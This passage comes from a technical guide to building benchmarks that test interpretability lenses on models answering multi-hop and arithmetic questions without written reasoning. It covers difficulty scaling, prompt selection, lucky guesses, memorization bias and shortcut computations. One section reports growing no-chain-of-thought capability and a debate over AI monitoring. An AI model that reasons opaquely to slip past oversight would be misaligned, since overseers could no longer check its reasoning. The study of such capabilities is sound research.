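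A score of 100 means that a model's ability equals the average difficulty of the 64 core rungs, which every model takes. The other 12 rungs are harder, and only the 35 strongest models took them. Nanda tested 24 candidates for this harder group and kept a rung only if at least two models scored significantly above its floor in a one-sided binomial test at the 5 percent level. On the rung with 12-step chains, which has 20 problems and a floor of 0.1, a model needed at least five correct answers. Each of the 12 rejected rungs had just one model above the floor. The same test would be useful to anyone who writes their own generator, since a rung that no model can solve can't separate models or test a lens.

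Version 15.2, which Nanda sealed on September 9, 2026, includes scores for 284 models, six of them below zero. A model that scores zero has odds of solving a given problem about a thousand times lower than a model that scores 100. Nanda recalculated every difficulty for this release, so its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A new model can be scored on the same scale without another recalculation if it attempts problems from at least 16 of the 19 domains.

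The index is less useful for predicting how a model will do on spider prompts, because a two-hop prompt requires both recalling facts and reasoning about them. The index excludes five sets of questions about obscure facts, which are scored separately because they test recall rather than reasoning. Two models with the same NCRI may also have very different strengths, since the index gives each model a single ability score.

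### What makes a generated task harder

The chain rungs differ only in the number of steps, so they are the benchmark's cleanest measure of how long a sequence a model can follow. But they are prone to collisions. In the six-step example, a model that had 17 instead of 2 after the fourth rule would then get 20 and still end at the correct answer, 10.

The configuration-file problems in *The NCRI domains* are closer to what a lens test needs. One of the easier ones sets `sable_limit` to 54. If `sable_limit` is above 50, a second value is set to `sable_limit` plus 6, which is 60 here. A later patch renames the second value, and another subtracts 8 from it unless it is above 66, so the answer is 52. The intermediate value, 60, does not appear in the prompt or the answer. Other patches change settings that don't affect the result, so the model also has to work out which patches matter.

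Another set of problems varies difficulty while keeping the number of steps the same. The model reads a bakery order and five messages that alter it. At the easier level, the messages refer to items by name or by fixed position. At the harder level, at least one message identifies an item by its position relative to another, such as "the item after the bagel". This raises the fitted difficulty from −0.47 to 1.42, which cuts the odds of solving a problem by a factor of more than six.

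Longer problems aren't always harder. Expressions with 8 to 12 arithmetic operations have a difficulty of 3.68, compared with 3.21 for those with 26. Only the strongest models took the longer ones, which may affect the estimate, but some long expressions may also be easier because a solver can skip steps. For example, one expression with 16 operations multiplies −61 by a quantity that rounds down to 0. A solver that notices the 0 can skip the multiplication, along with a value that a benchmark designer might have listed as an intermediate step.

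Generated problems can have shortcuts that their author didn't intend. In one set, the model reads a list of sums and must find the most frequent result. No wrong result appeared more than twice, so the first result to appear a third time was always right. After this was fixed, a list of 48 sums had a difficulty of 3.81, slightly above the 3.76 of a list with 64. In another set, where one of many distance statements is wrong, checking groups of three statements solves a larger share of the problems as the lists get longer. A rung's difficulty therefore measures how often models fail on it, but not what they do when they succeed.

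### Recalling facts and doing sums

Greenblatt's multi-hop questions are closer to the builder's own prompts because the model has to recall every fact. Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, because Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single hops correctly. If combining hops added no errors, it would get almost every two-hop question right.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop. One table, for example, matched years with winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics and left out years with more than one winner. With the tables and the question repeated, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75 percent of those with four hops. It could follow a chain of four steps when it only had to match strings in the prompt, but it could rarely recall a fact and immediately use it to recall another.

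Two questions that another AI researcher, Leo Gao, posed in January 2023 show the same thing on a smaller scale. The first asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The second asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, since 76 + 6 = 82. Opus 4.5 got this wrong in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20 percent of the time without filler and 80 percent with it.

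On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 percent when the sum was the answer and 7.3 percent when it had to name the element with that number. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 and 36 percent. The arithmetic is the same in both sets, and the element names are well known. The result fits the suspicion of Balesni and colleagues that a model may be able to give a value as an answer without being able to use it to look something up. The element question is in principle the better test of an intermediate step, but very few prompts may be usable with Opus 4.5.

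Sums of several facts are easier than chains of the same length, because the model can recall the facts in parallel. When Gemini 3 Pro added six facts, 75 percent of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, although the median total was 288. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would lose this information. An answer that is off by 3 suggests that the model retrieved most of the facts and possibly got one slightly wrong.

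The choice of facts also matters, because a change that makes a question set easier for one model can make it harder for a stronger one. When the questions used better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award, and the new set had no questions about awards.

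### How quickly the limits have moved

Greenblatt's scores date from the start of 2026, when every model in the study was at or near chance on four hops, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made them outdated by September. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without written reasoning, although it still gets some wrong. Greenblatt had earlier found that filler and repeats helped in mathematics, and Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that Astra seems able to solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head".

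Researchers also measure this progress by how long the tasks would take a person. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task that models can complete without written reasoning, at a 50% success rate, had doubled roughly every year. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything in the test suite right. The UK's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks.

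Part of the jump may come from a change in how a single forward pass works. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. This would increase its opaque serial depth, and "layer 20" would no longer refer to a single point in the computation.

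Someone building a benchmark for a small open model can't reuse any of these numbers. But they show how quickly a prompt set can go out of date, since four-hop questions that had nothing for a lens to find in January may be usable on a model released in September.

### The same problem in six formats

Even for a single model, an accuracy figure applies only to the wording used to measure it. StateBench, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, tests this by writing each problem in six formats. The problems involve *state tracking*, which means keeping track of values that change during a text.

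*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes four levels of difficulty. The benchmark's generator writes a problem with swaps, then derives the other three from it, so that all four have the same variables and number of updates. In this invented example, a starts at 5 and b at 8, and the values wrap around at 10.

| Level | Updates | Final values | What a solver needs |
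|---|---|---|---|
| General | swap a and b | a = 8, b = 5 | The current values of both variables |
| Soluble | add 3 to a, add 7 to b | a = 8, b = 5 | The current value of each variable |
| Aperiodic | set a to 8, set b to 5 | a = 8, b = 5 | The latest update to each variable |
| R-trivial | set a to 5, set b to 8 | a = 5, b = 8 | Any update to each variable |

The last two levels, aperiodic and r-trivial, require only retrieval. Wiggers (2026) writes in *StateBench* that some state-tracking problems need only the latest update. For example, if the last line about *a* in an aperiodic problem with 50 updates sets it to 8, every earlier value of *a* is irrelevant to the answer. A lens that doesn't show those values has missed nothing that the task requires. In an r-trivial problem, the values never change. The answer depends on earlier updates only at the soluble and general levels, and even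 there a solver can combine the updates in some other order.

Real models may not build up the state step by step either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* finds that they collect the relevant information at the last token instead of updating the state as they read.

A model can fail a problem in one format that it solves in another. Small models with 275 million parameters got nearly all the r-trivial problems right when they were written in the style of RULER, an older test of retrieval from long texts. When the same problems described changes to spreadsheet cells, the models scored close to chance, which is one in five because each problem has five possible final states. These problems need only retrieval, so the depth of reasoning can't explain the failure. Models with 7 billion parameters were less sensitive to format, but they also did better on long sequences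 in the RULER style.

The paper's main results for these models are their best scores across the six formats. Using the best score is a fair way to test whether a model has an ability at all, but it overstates how well the model will do in a format that someone else picks. Even by this measure, all the pretrained models were at chance on general problems.

The paper also tests larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They did well on the two retrieval levels but fell to chance on the others once the text reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These are reasoning models, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of direct answering.

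A builder whose model fails a prompt should therefore try another wording before concluding that the hops are too hard. "The animal that spins webs has this many legs:" requires the same hops as the original spider prompt but may get a different result. It also puts the description before the question, so the builder has to record the new reading position along with the new score.

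## Selecting prompts of the right difficulty for a given model

The model answered 186 of the 310 prompts correctly in its first run, but the builder shouldn't just keep those 186. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, and the wrong answers have different causes. If the model has never learned how many legs a scorpion has, a prompt that needs this fact can't test a lens. If the model knows both facts a prompt needs but fails to combine them, that prompt is worth keeping for comparison. Telling these cases apart takes a few thousand more short runs.

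### Testing each hop, then the whole

The builder splits every two-hop prompt into two single-hop prompts. For the spider prompt, these are "The animal that spins webs is the", which should give "spider", and "The number of legs on a spider is", which should give 8. The selection then has four steps:

1. Ask each single-hop prompt in several wordings, with the model answering directly.
2. Drop the two-hop prompt if the model doesn't know one of the hops.
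3. Ask the full prompt in several wordings, again with direct answers.
4. Keep the prompt if the model is right often enough.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) applied checks of this kind to 82,020 questions generated from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". This one counted as a success only if the model answered Yoko Ono and also completed "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon. The model didn't also have to complete the second hop, "The spouse of John Lennon is". A builder should add that check, because a model that answers the full question but fails the second hop probably didn't reach its answer by combining the two hops.

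A model may answer each hop correctly on its own and still fail to combine them, as Karmim and colleagues found with invented biographies. The builder therefore needs the last two steps as well.

Suppose 70 of the 310 prompts fail a single-hop check. The model fails only the first hop in 25 of them, only the second in 35, and both in 10. It still answered 15 of these 70 correctly in the first run. It may have guessed or taken a shortcut, or the single-hop wording may have confused it. In any case, the builder has no good reason to expect the intermediate in the model's activations, and drops all 70, leaving 240.

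### Choosing a threshold

Rewording a prompt tests a model's reliability better than repeating it five times verbatim. New wording changes the activations, so it can show whether a success depended on the particular phrasing. Repeating the same text produces essentially the same activations, so only the sampled output token varies, and the builder could learn as much by looking up the probability of the correct answer.

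The builder then has to decide how many wordings the model must get right. The table shows how often a prompt would pass under three rules, assuming the wordings succeed or fail independently.

| Share of all possible wordings the model gets right | Passes if 1 of 1 is right | Passes if at least 4 of 5 are right | Passes if 5 of 5 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 3% |
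| 90% | 90% | 92% | 59% |

A single run lets through half of the prompts that the model gets right only half the time. Requiring five correct answers out of five removes almost all of those, but it also discards 41 percent of the prompts that the model gets right nine times in ten. Requiring four out of five is a reasonable compromise. Real wordings of a prompt have a lot in common, so the model tends to succeed or fail on them together, and the rule won't separate prompts as cleanly as the table suggests.

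The right threshold depends on how the benchmark will be used. If each missed intermediate will count against a lens, the threshold should be strict, since an unreliable prompt could make a good lens look bad. A builder who only wants to rank several lenses on the same prompts can be more lenient, because unreliable prompts lower all the scores and a larger set of prompts makes the ranking more precise.

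The model passes 168 of the 240 prompts, or 70 percent, under the four-out-of-five rule. It answered 171 correctly in the first run, but 11 of those fail the rule, and 8 that it missed pass when the builder tries other wordings. For each prompt that passes, the builder records a wording that the model answered correctly and uses it in all later tests, because the activations for a failed wording may not contain the intermediate.

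### How many correct answers are guesses

A model that can't solve a prompt still gives an answer, which is sometimes right. The scoring formula in *nocot-bench* makes it possible to estimate how often this happens. Let s be the share of prompts that the model solves and c the chance floor. The model guesses on the remaining 1 − s and gets a fraction c of them right, so its accuracy is

P = s + c(1 − s).

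The wrong answers are the unsuccessful guesses, so 1 − P = (1 − c)(1 − s), which gives 1 − s = (1 − P)/(1 − c). Lucky guesses make up c(1 − s) of all the prompts. Dividing by P gives their share of the correct answers:

G = c(1 − P) / ((1 − c)P).

With 70 percent accuracy and a floor of 0.10, G is (0.10 × 0.30)/(0.90 × 0.70) = 0.03/0.63, or about 5 percent. With 25 percent accuracy and a floor of 0.143, it is (0.143 × 0.75)/(0.857 × 0.25) = 0.107/0.214, or about 50 percent. Both floors come from chain problems in *The NCRI domains*.

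| Accuracy | Chance floor | Share of correct answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.05 | 16% |
| 25% | 0.143 | 50% |
| 33% | 0.286 | 81% |

A benchmark builder who has to use hard prompts can gain a lot by reducing the model's chance of guessing correctly, for example by asking questions with more possible answers.

The same calculation works with whole prompts. Suppose a fixed guess for each kind of question would get 10 percent of the builder's 240 prompts right. The model misses 72, which should be 90 percent of the prompts it can't solve, so it can't solve about 80. It gets the other 8 right by guessing, and these make up about 5 percent of its 168 correct answers.

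Testing several wordings doesn't necessarily remove these 8 lucky guesses. It exposes random guessing, but a model that defaults to 4 when it can't work out the number of legs will give the same answer to every wording. There may also be more than 8, because a model that has narrowed down the possible answers guesses correctly more often than the floor implies. If it guesses correctly 30 percent of the time, the 72 wrong answers imply about 103 unsolved prompts, so about 31 of the successes, or 18 percent, were lucky guesses.

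Correct guesses make a lens look worse than it is. If half the correct answers in a set are guesses, even a perfect lens might show the intermediate for only half of them, and the benchmark's builder could wrongly conclude that the lens misses the rest. The effect may be smaller in practice, because a model can identify the intermediate, such as a spider, and then guess its number of legs.

### Anthropic's tests on a weaker model

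Neel Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated Anthropic's lens tests on Qwen 3.6 27B after Anthropic gave them an early draft of the paper it announced in July with *A global workspace in language models* (2026). They had to write new prompts for all the sets and adapt the difficulty to what Qwen could do, according to Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. They hadn't refined the prompts much, and Nanda expects this to account for some of the differences from Anthropic's results.

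Readouts were scored by how high the lens ranked the intermediate. Swaps, which replaced one intermediate with another, were scored by how much the probability of the new correct answer rose. Both were compared with the results of using the Chinese word for the intermediate, or the answer itself, instead. The readouts were also compared with those of the logit lens.

| Set | Result on Qwen | Nanda's interpretation |
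|---|---|---|
| Typo | Replicated | |
| Multilingual | Replicated for both readouts and swaps | |
| Association | Low scores | A success, because the dataset accepted only one word per prompt and related words ranked well |
| Multihop | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate | The facts weren't hard enough |
| Poetry | Failed to replicate | Experimenter error or a weaker model |
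| Arithmetic | Failed to replicate | Experimenter error or a weaker model |

Because some experiments succeeded, a general fault in the lens is unlikely to explain the failures. The team computed the lens from only 25 short texts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but Anthropic's tests found that 10 texts worked almost as well. A mistake specific to the poetry or arithmetic experiments is still possible.

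For arithmetic, the selection procedure could help decide between Nanda's two explanations. If Qwen can't answer "(4 + 17) × 2" directly, the model is too weak for the prompt, and the missing 21 can't be used to judge the lens. If Qwen answers reliably, an error in the experiment or a problem with the format becomes more likely. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into separate digits, and a lens that ranks single tokens can't show 21 as one item in those models, however easy the sum is.

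Poetry is harder to check, because even a model that rhymes reliably may not have planned the rhyme.

The multihop result is the most instructive for benchmark builders because the prompts seem to have been too easy, even though the team had written them for a weaker model. Swapping the intermediate appeared to have a weak but real effect until the team compared it more closely with swapping the answer. Nanda blames closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

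That explanation is plausible but untested. The same result could occur if Qwen recalled the answers without using the intermediates, or if the lens represented Qwen's intermediates less accurately than its answers. One way to test Nanda's explanation would be to sort the prompts Qwen can answer by how closely the intermediate and the answer are related. If he is right, swapping the intermediate should work relatively better on the less related pairs.

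The ranking measure can also hide a difficulty problem. The team averaged ranks with the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to ranks near the top. Suppose a lens ranks the intermediate second on every prompt where the model forms one, and thousands of places down on the others. The same lens, working equally well, would have an average rank of 2 if the model forms the intermediate on every prompt, about 4 if it does so on half of them, and about 20 if it does so on a tenth.

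Very hard sets may not show which lens is better. *The Jacobian lens* compares two lenses on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, using a score that rises when a relevant concept becomes readable earlier and in more layers. On poetry, the Jacobian lens scored 0.039 and the logit lens 0.031. On association, the Jacobian lens scored 0.053 and the logit lens 0.003. The Jacobian lens scored higher on both sets, but little was readable with either lens.

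### Why each model needs its own set

The Qwen team couldn't reuse Anthropic's prompts, and Biran and colleagues likewise selected questions separately for each of their six models. They used partial-input tests to eliminate about 11,700 questions for LLaMA 3 70B and 8,000 for Pythia 12B. They then sampled from the questions each model answered correctly, taking at most 100 for each type of intermediate, which left 656 questions for LLaMA 3 70B and 172 for Pythia 12B.

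Using a separate set of prompts for each model makes the models hard to compare. If a lens finds 80 percent of the intermediates in one model and 60 percent in another, the second model's prompts may simply have been harder. Using only prompts that both models answer reliably avoids this problem but can leave very few prompts. If two models each answer 70 percent of the prompts and their successes are unrelated, they have 49 percent in common. The shared prompts are also limited to those the weaker model can answer, and the stronger model may have memorized the answers to many of these. It seems best to report results on both the shared prompts and each model's own set.

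### What selecting correct answers favors

Keeping only the prompts that a model gets right can increase the share of memorized answers. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20 of 100 prompts and has to combine two facts to answer the other 80. If it combines facts correctly 75 percent of the time, filtering keeps 20 + 60 = 80 prompts, and 25 percent of their answers are memorized. If it succeeds only 5 percent of the time, filtering keeps 20 + 4 = 24 prompts, and 83 percent of their answers are memorized. The bias is therefore worst for the weakest models, which also most need an easier set.

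The results of Karmim and colleagues show how extreme this can get. Their best model correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about people whose facts it had seen combined in pretraining, but only 1 percent of those about everyone else. With equal numbers of questions about each group, nearly all the correct answers would be about the first group. Single-hop checks wouldn't prevent this, because the model knew 82 percent of the single facts about the second group. The effect may be much weaker in a large model trained on ordinary text.

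The builder can look for the same pattern in the running set. Before selection, 54 of the 240 prompts are marked because a public document contains both the name in the description and the answer. The model passes 48 of these (89 percent), but only 120 of the other 186 (65 percent), so selection raises the marked share from 23 to 29 percent. This suggests memorization but doesn't prove it, because documents also mention famous people and places more often, and the model may find facts about them easier to combine.

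### Reducing the bias

One remedy is to keep the 72 prompts for which the model knows both hops but doesn't reliably answer the whole question, and compare them with the 168 successes. If a lens shows the intermediate equally often in both groups, the intermediate's presence doesn't explain why the model succeeds.

Biran and colleagues found something close to this. They copied activations into a separate prompt that made the model describe them, and checked whether it named the intermediate. LLaMA 3 8B did so for 46 percent of the prompts it had answered correctly (successes) and 46 percent of those it had answered incorrectly (failures). Across the six models, the ranges were 46 to 75 percent for successes and 41 to 78 percent for failures. The test was lenient, because a prompt counted if any one of about 3,000 attempts on a 32-layer model named the intermediate. The gap was much larger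 for the final answer, which the researchers could recover in 71 to 86 percent of successes and 33 to 65 percent of failures.

Some failures may occur because the model identifies the intermediate too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying an activation from a later layer back to an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to work with. For up to 66 percent of the failures, at least one such copy produced the correct answer. They chose the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the results, so this figure is an upper bound on what a fixed choice of layers would achieve.

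The intermediate can therefore be readable even on a prompt the model fails, and the builder shouldn't mark a lens wrong for showing it or for showing nothing. Failed prompts are useful for comparison, but they can't replace the main set.

Another remedy is to report results separately for each level of difficulty. On the generated arithmetic problems in *The NCRI domains*, the *nocot-bench* formula predicts that a model with an ability of 2 would get more than 99 percent right with one or two operations, almost none of them by guessing. With 8 to 12 operations, it would get 23 percent right, and 31 percent of those correct answers would be guesses. A combined score would hide this difference. The drawback is that each level has few problems. The harder level has 12, so the model would get about three right, probably one of them by guessing.

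Prompts based on recalled facts have no built-in difficulty levels, but the builder can group them by how many wordings of each prompt the model answered correctly. If a lens does well only on prompts the model answered correctly in all five wordings, its misses on the rest may be due to the model's unreliable answers. If swapping the intermediate step works worse on the five-out-of-five prompts than on the rest, the model may have memorized many of the answers to the five-out-of-five prompts.

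Held-out selection chooses prompts using one set of wordings and measures their reliability on a fresh set, which corrects for prompts that passed by luck. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts correctly 90 percent of the time and another 100 half the time. The four-out-of-five rule keeps about 92 of the first group and 19 of the second. The kept prompts average 91 percent in the selection runs but only about 83 percent on new wordings. Held-out selection doesn't remove memorized prompts, because a model that has memorized an answer will usually pass the new wordings too.

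The builder can accept or reject whole families of prompts, such as every question about the capital of a described country, instead of choosing prompts individually. *nocot-bench* does this with its hardest levels, keeping or dropping all the problems at a level together. If the model gets 90 percent of a family right, the builder keeps the other 10 percent too. Memorized prompts are then no more likely to be kept than others in the same family, although a family full of memorized answers is still more likely to pass. However, some prompts will have no intermediate step to find, which lowers every lens's score a little.

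The best protection against memorized pairs is to include some prompts the model can't have seen. Balesni and colleagues created such prompts by combining an invented fact with a real one, and the builder's animal-scoring game does so without further training. If a lens finds the intermediate about as often on these prompts as on the 168 ordinary ones, selection probably hasn't distorted the result much. A large gap is harder to interpret because the new prompts may also be more difficult. The builder should therefore match the two groups on how reliably the model answers them.

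## How models reach the right answer without the intended intermediate

The model reliably answers 168 of the builder's prompts, and earlier tests removed many prompts whose answers it could have guessed or memorized. It may still solve some of the 168 without using the intended intermediate. Most of these alternative computations are valid ways to get the answer, so checking the answer won't reveal them.

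### Adding up associations

In Nanda's champagne example, from *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the model could reach "Paris" without first settling on a country. The vector it uses to score "Paris" as a possible next word may be close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" vector. Or the two words may share a "Frenchness" vector, which gives "Paris" when combined with "capital city" and "France" when combined with "country".

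This table shows the idea with invented scores.

| Candidate | Score from "champagne" | Score from "capital city" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| France | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Rome | 0 | 3 | 3 |

France has the highest score in the "champagne" column, so a lens might show it partway through the network. But Paris would outscore Rome by the same margin if France weren't on the list.

Models seem to recall single facts by adding up scores like these. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They measured how much each attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, contributed to the answer. Some heads read "Colosseum" and raised the scores of related words, including Italy and Rome. Others read "country of" and raised the scores of many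 countries, whatever the subject was. The sum favoured Italy much more reliably than either group did alone. The heads that read the subject could also raise the scores of irrelevant answers, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". These prompts need only one hop, so the results don't show a model skipping a hop, but they make the champagne argument more plausible.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked directly for skipped hops, mainly in Llama 3 3B. They analysed only cases where the model could do each hop separately and also answer the whole question. When the task was to give an English word's antonym in Spanish, the logit lens clearly showed the English antonym first, such as "authentic" on the way from "bogus" to "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no sign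 of the director.

On most prompts, the model seemed to use one route rather than a mixture of both. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each prompt by how high the intermediate ranked at its best layer, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. In 82 percent of cases, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The scores were only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22), so a benchmark builder can't infer a model's route from its accuracy.

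The geometry of the word vectors was a better predictor of how visible the intermediate was. For each task, the researchers used 100 examples to fit one fixed shift from the input's vector to the answer's vector, then tested it on the rest. The better the shift predicted the answer, the less visible the intermediate was (r² = 0.65, and about the same on average in other models). This roughly fits Nanda's argument, since a relation the model can represent as one shift needs no intermediate step.

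The film result may partly reflect how the model writes years. Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers only up to 999, so the first token of "1942" is probably "194", which gives only the decade. The model may be able to infer the decade from the film's title alone. It might need the director only for the last digit, which it produces in a later forward pass.

Models can most easily take this route on questions about capitals, currencies and languages, because the same simple relation holds for many well-known pairs. A benchmark builder can fit the same kind of shift to each family of questions and favour families where it predicts answers poorly. Naming both relations in the prompt may also help. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model only solved examples and a bare film title, because naming the relations might have encouraged it to work in two steps. A benchmark builder wants the model to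 work in two steps, so "The birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* is" is the better prompt.

Another remedy is to make the associations point to a wrong answer. "The capital city of the country that beat France in the 2022 World Cup final is" should end in "Buenos Aires", but a model that just adds "France" to "capital city" gets "Paris". The animal-scoring game also helps because the scores change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't have stored a shift for them.

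Suppose 60 of the 168 prompts ask for a capital, currency or language. The builder keeps these prompts but marks them so that their results can be reported separately.

### Arithmetic without the textbook steps

A solver can find 17 + 25 without working out the carry, which seems like an ideal intermediate because the usual written method requires it. The last digit must be 2, because 7 + 5 ends in 2. If the solver also knows that 17 is between 15 and 19 and that 25 is between 23 and 27, it can tell that the sum is between 38 and 46. The only number in that range that ends in 2 is 42.

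Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found partial rules of this kind in four open models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", each of these neurons adds a little to the score of the correct answer, 158. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

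The model needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, in each of the middle and late layers to perform well, and 91 percent of these fitted a rule that the researchers could recognise. Turning off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on prompts where that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The model could still answer many of the affected prompts correctly because other rules also favoured the right number.

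*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more orderly method in three models of similar size, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. These models represent each number from 0 to 99 as a position on a line combined with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, are at the same point.

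Adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. On the 10-number dial, each unit is 36 degrees, so 17 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. They add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 after subtracting a full turn, the position of 2. On the 100-number dial, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 61.2 and 90. They add up to 151.2, the position of 42. Even a slightly inaccurate reading of the 100-number dial gives the approximate size of the answer, and the 10-number dial gives the last digit. The carry corresponds to the full turn of the 10-number dial, but the method doesn't have to record that turn.

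To test whether the models use these circles, the researchers replaced a number's activation with a reconstruction built from nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle. In GPT-J, the reconstruction had 86 percent of the effect on the answer that restoring the full activation had, compared with 73 percent for a standard compression with the same number of dimensions. The researchers also found layers that appeared to build the representation of the sum and later layers that turned it into an answer, but they couldn't isolate the exact operation that combines the two numbers.

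The two groups disagree about whether this counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic patterns as only part of a broader mix of rules. Neither account includes a separate carry, which matters more to a benchmark builder than the disagreement does. But both groups studied models that read a number like 226 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time may add differently.

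Finding the textbook intermediate with a probe doesn't settle the matter either. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D is

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where positions count from 0 at the right and the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 255/16 ≈ 15.9. It rounds down to 15, which is the answer. The formula suggests Bᴰ and the quotient as natural intermediates. The models were 99.83 percent accurate on new pairs of numbers and bases, and probes recovered both quantities almost perfectly at the token that gave D.

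The researchers then replaced what the output positions read from that token with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the output positions were using the quotient stored there, changing N or B in the other prompt should have changed the answer, but it never did. Changing D switched the answer to the other prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The output positions therefore used only D, the digit position, from that token, although the quotient was there too. A wider search suggested that N, B and D reach the output mostly by separate paths and combine late. The models might still compute a quotient at the output positions, which the researchers didn't fully analyse.

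In a calculation with several operations, the result of the first operation is probably a safer intermediate than a step inside one operation, such as a carry. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, interventions on the activations of Claude Opus 4.5 confirmed the order of steps that the lens had shown. A solver can still rearrange a calculation that includes multiplication, as in the (2 + 3) × 4 example. Rearranging is harder when the task asks for the product of the digits of 17 + 25, which is 4 × 2 = 8, although sums of 18, 24 and 81 would also give 8.

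### Grouping the steps differently

Tasks that track a changing state seem to offer an intermediate after every step. Suppose three cups start in the order ABC and someone makes four moves.

| Move | Order after the move |
|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first two cups | BAC |
| 2. Swap the last two cups | BCA |
| 3. Swap the first two cups | CBA |
| 4. Move the last cup to the front | ACB |

A solver can also combine the moves in pairs before touching the cups. Moves 1 and 2 together take the first cup to the end. Moves 3 and 4 together swap the first and last cups. Applying these two combined moves to ABC gives BCA and then ACB, the correct answer. The solver never forms BAC or CBA, so a benchmark that requires a lens to show CBA would score a correct readout as wrong.

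*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers can simulate any machine with a finite number of states without working through the states one by one, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Many machines need even fewer layers. For instance, a single layer can tell whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones by counting them and checking whether the total is divisible by 2, without switching between odd and even at each step.

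The researchers also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using sequences of 100 steps. The best runs were more than 99 percent accurate on every machine. But accuracy on the odd-or-even task fell when the test lists had unusual numbers of ones or were longer than those in training. One would expect this drop from a model that had learned to interpret only the totals it had seen. A builder who controls the training data can use the same test, because the total should have little effect on a model that updates an odd-or-even state at each step.

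Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, probed models they had trained on rearrangements of three or five objects. If a model applied one move per layer, a probe at layer 4 should find the correct running state for about the first 4 moves. If each layer instead combined groups of moves into groups twice as long, the probe should find the correct state for about the first 16. The results matched the doubling pattern, and the researchers found no evidence of step-by-step tracking.

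Some models also used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether an arrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach. In the cup example, moves 1 to 3 are one swap each, and move 4 counts as two. The total is five, so the final order must be BAC, CBA or ACB, the three orders that an odd number of swaps can produce. These models worked out the parity early and used grouping to find the rest of the answer.

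Small differences in training, in some cases only the order of the examples, could determine which method a model learned. Initially training a model to predict parity led it to use the parity method later. Two copies of the same model can therefore both perform well on a task but use different intermediates.

Li and colleagues trained their models to output the state after every move, so CBA would appear at the third move in the cup example. But a model that groups moves in pairs doesn't need CBA to get the final order at the fourth move. A lens could therefore show every running state even though the final answer used only some of them. For other machines, the computation can be divided in other ways. A proof in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* builds a network from blocks of layers that each add one component of the state, so the earlier blocks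 contain only part of each state.

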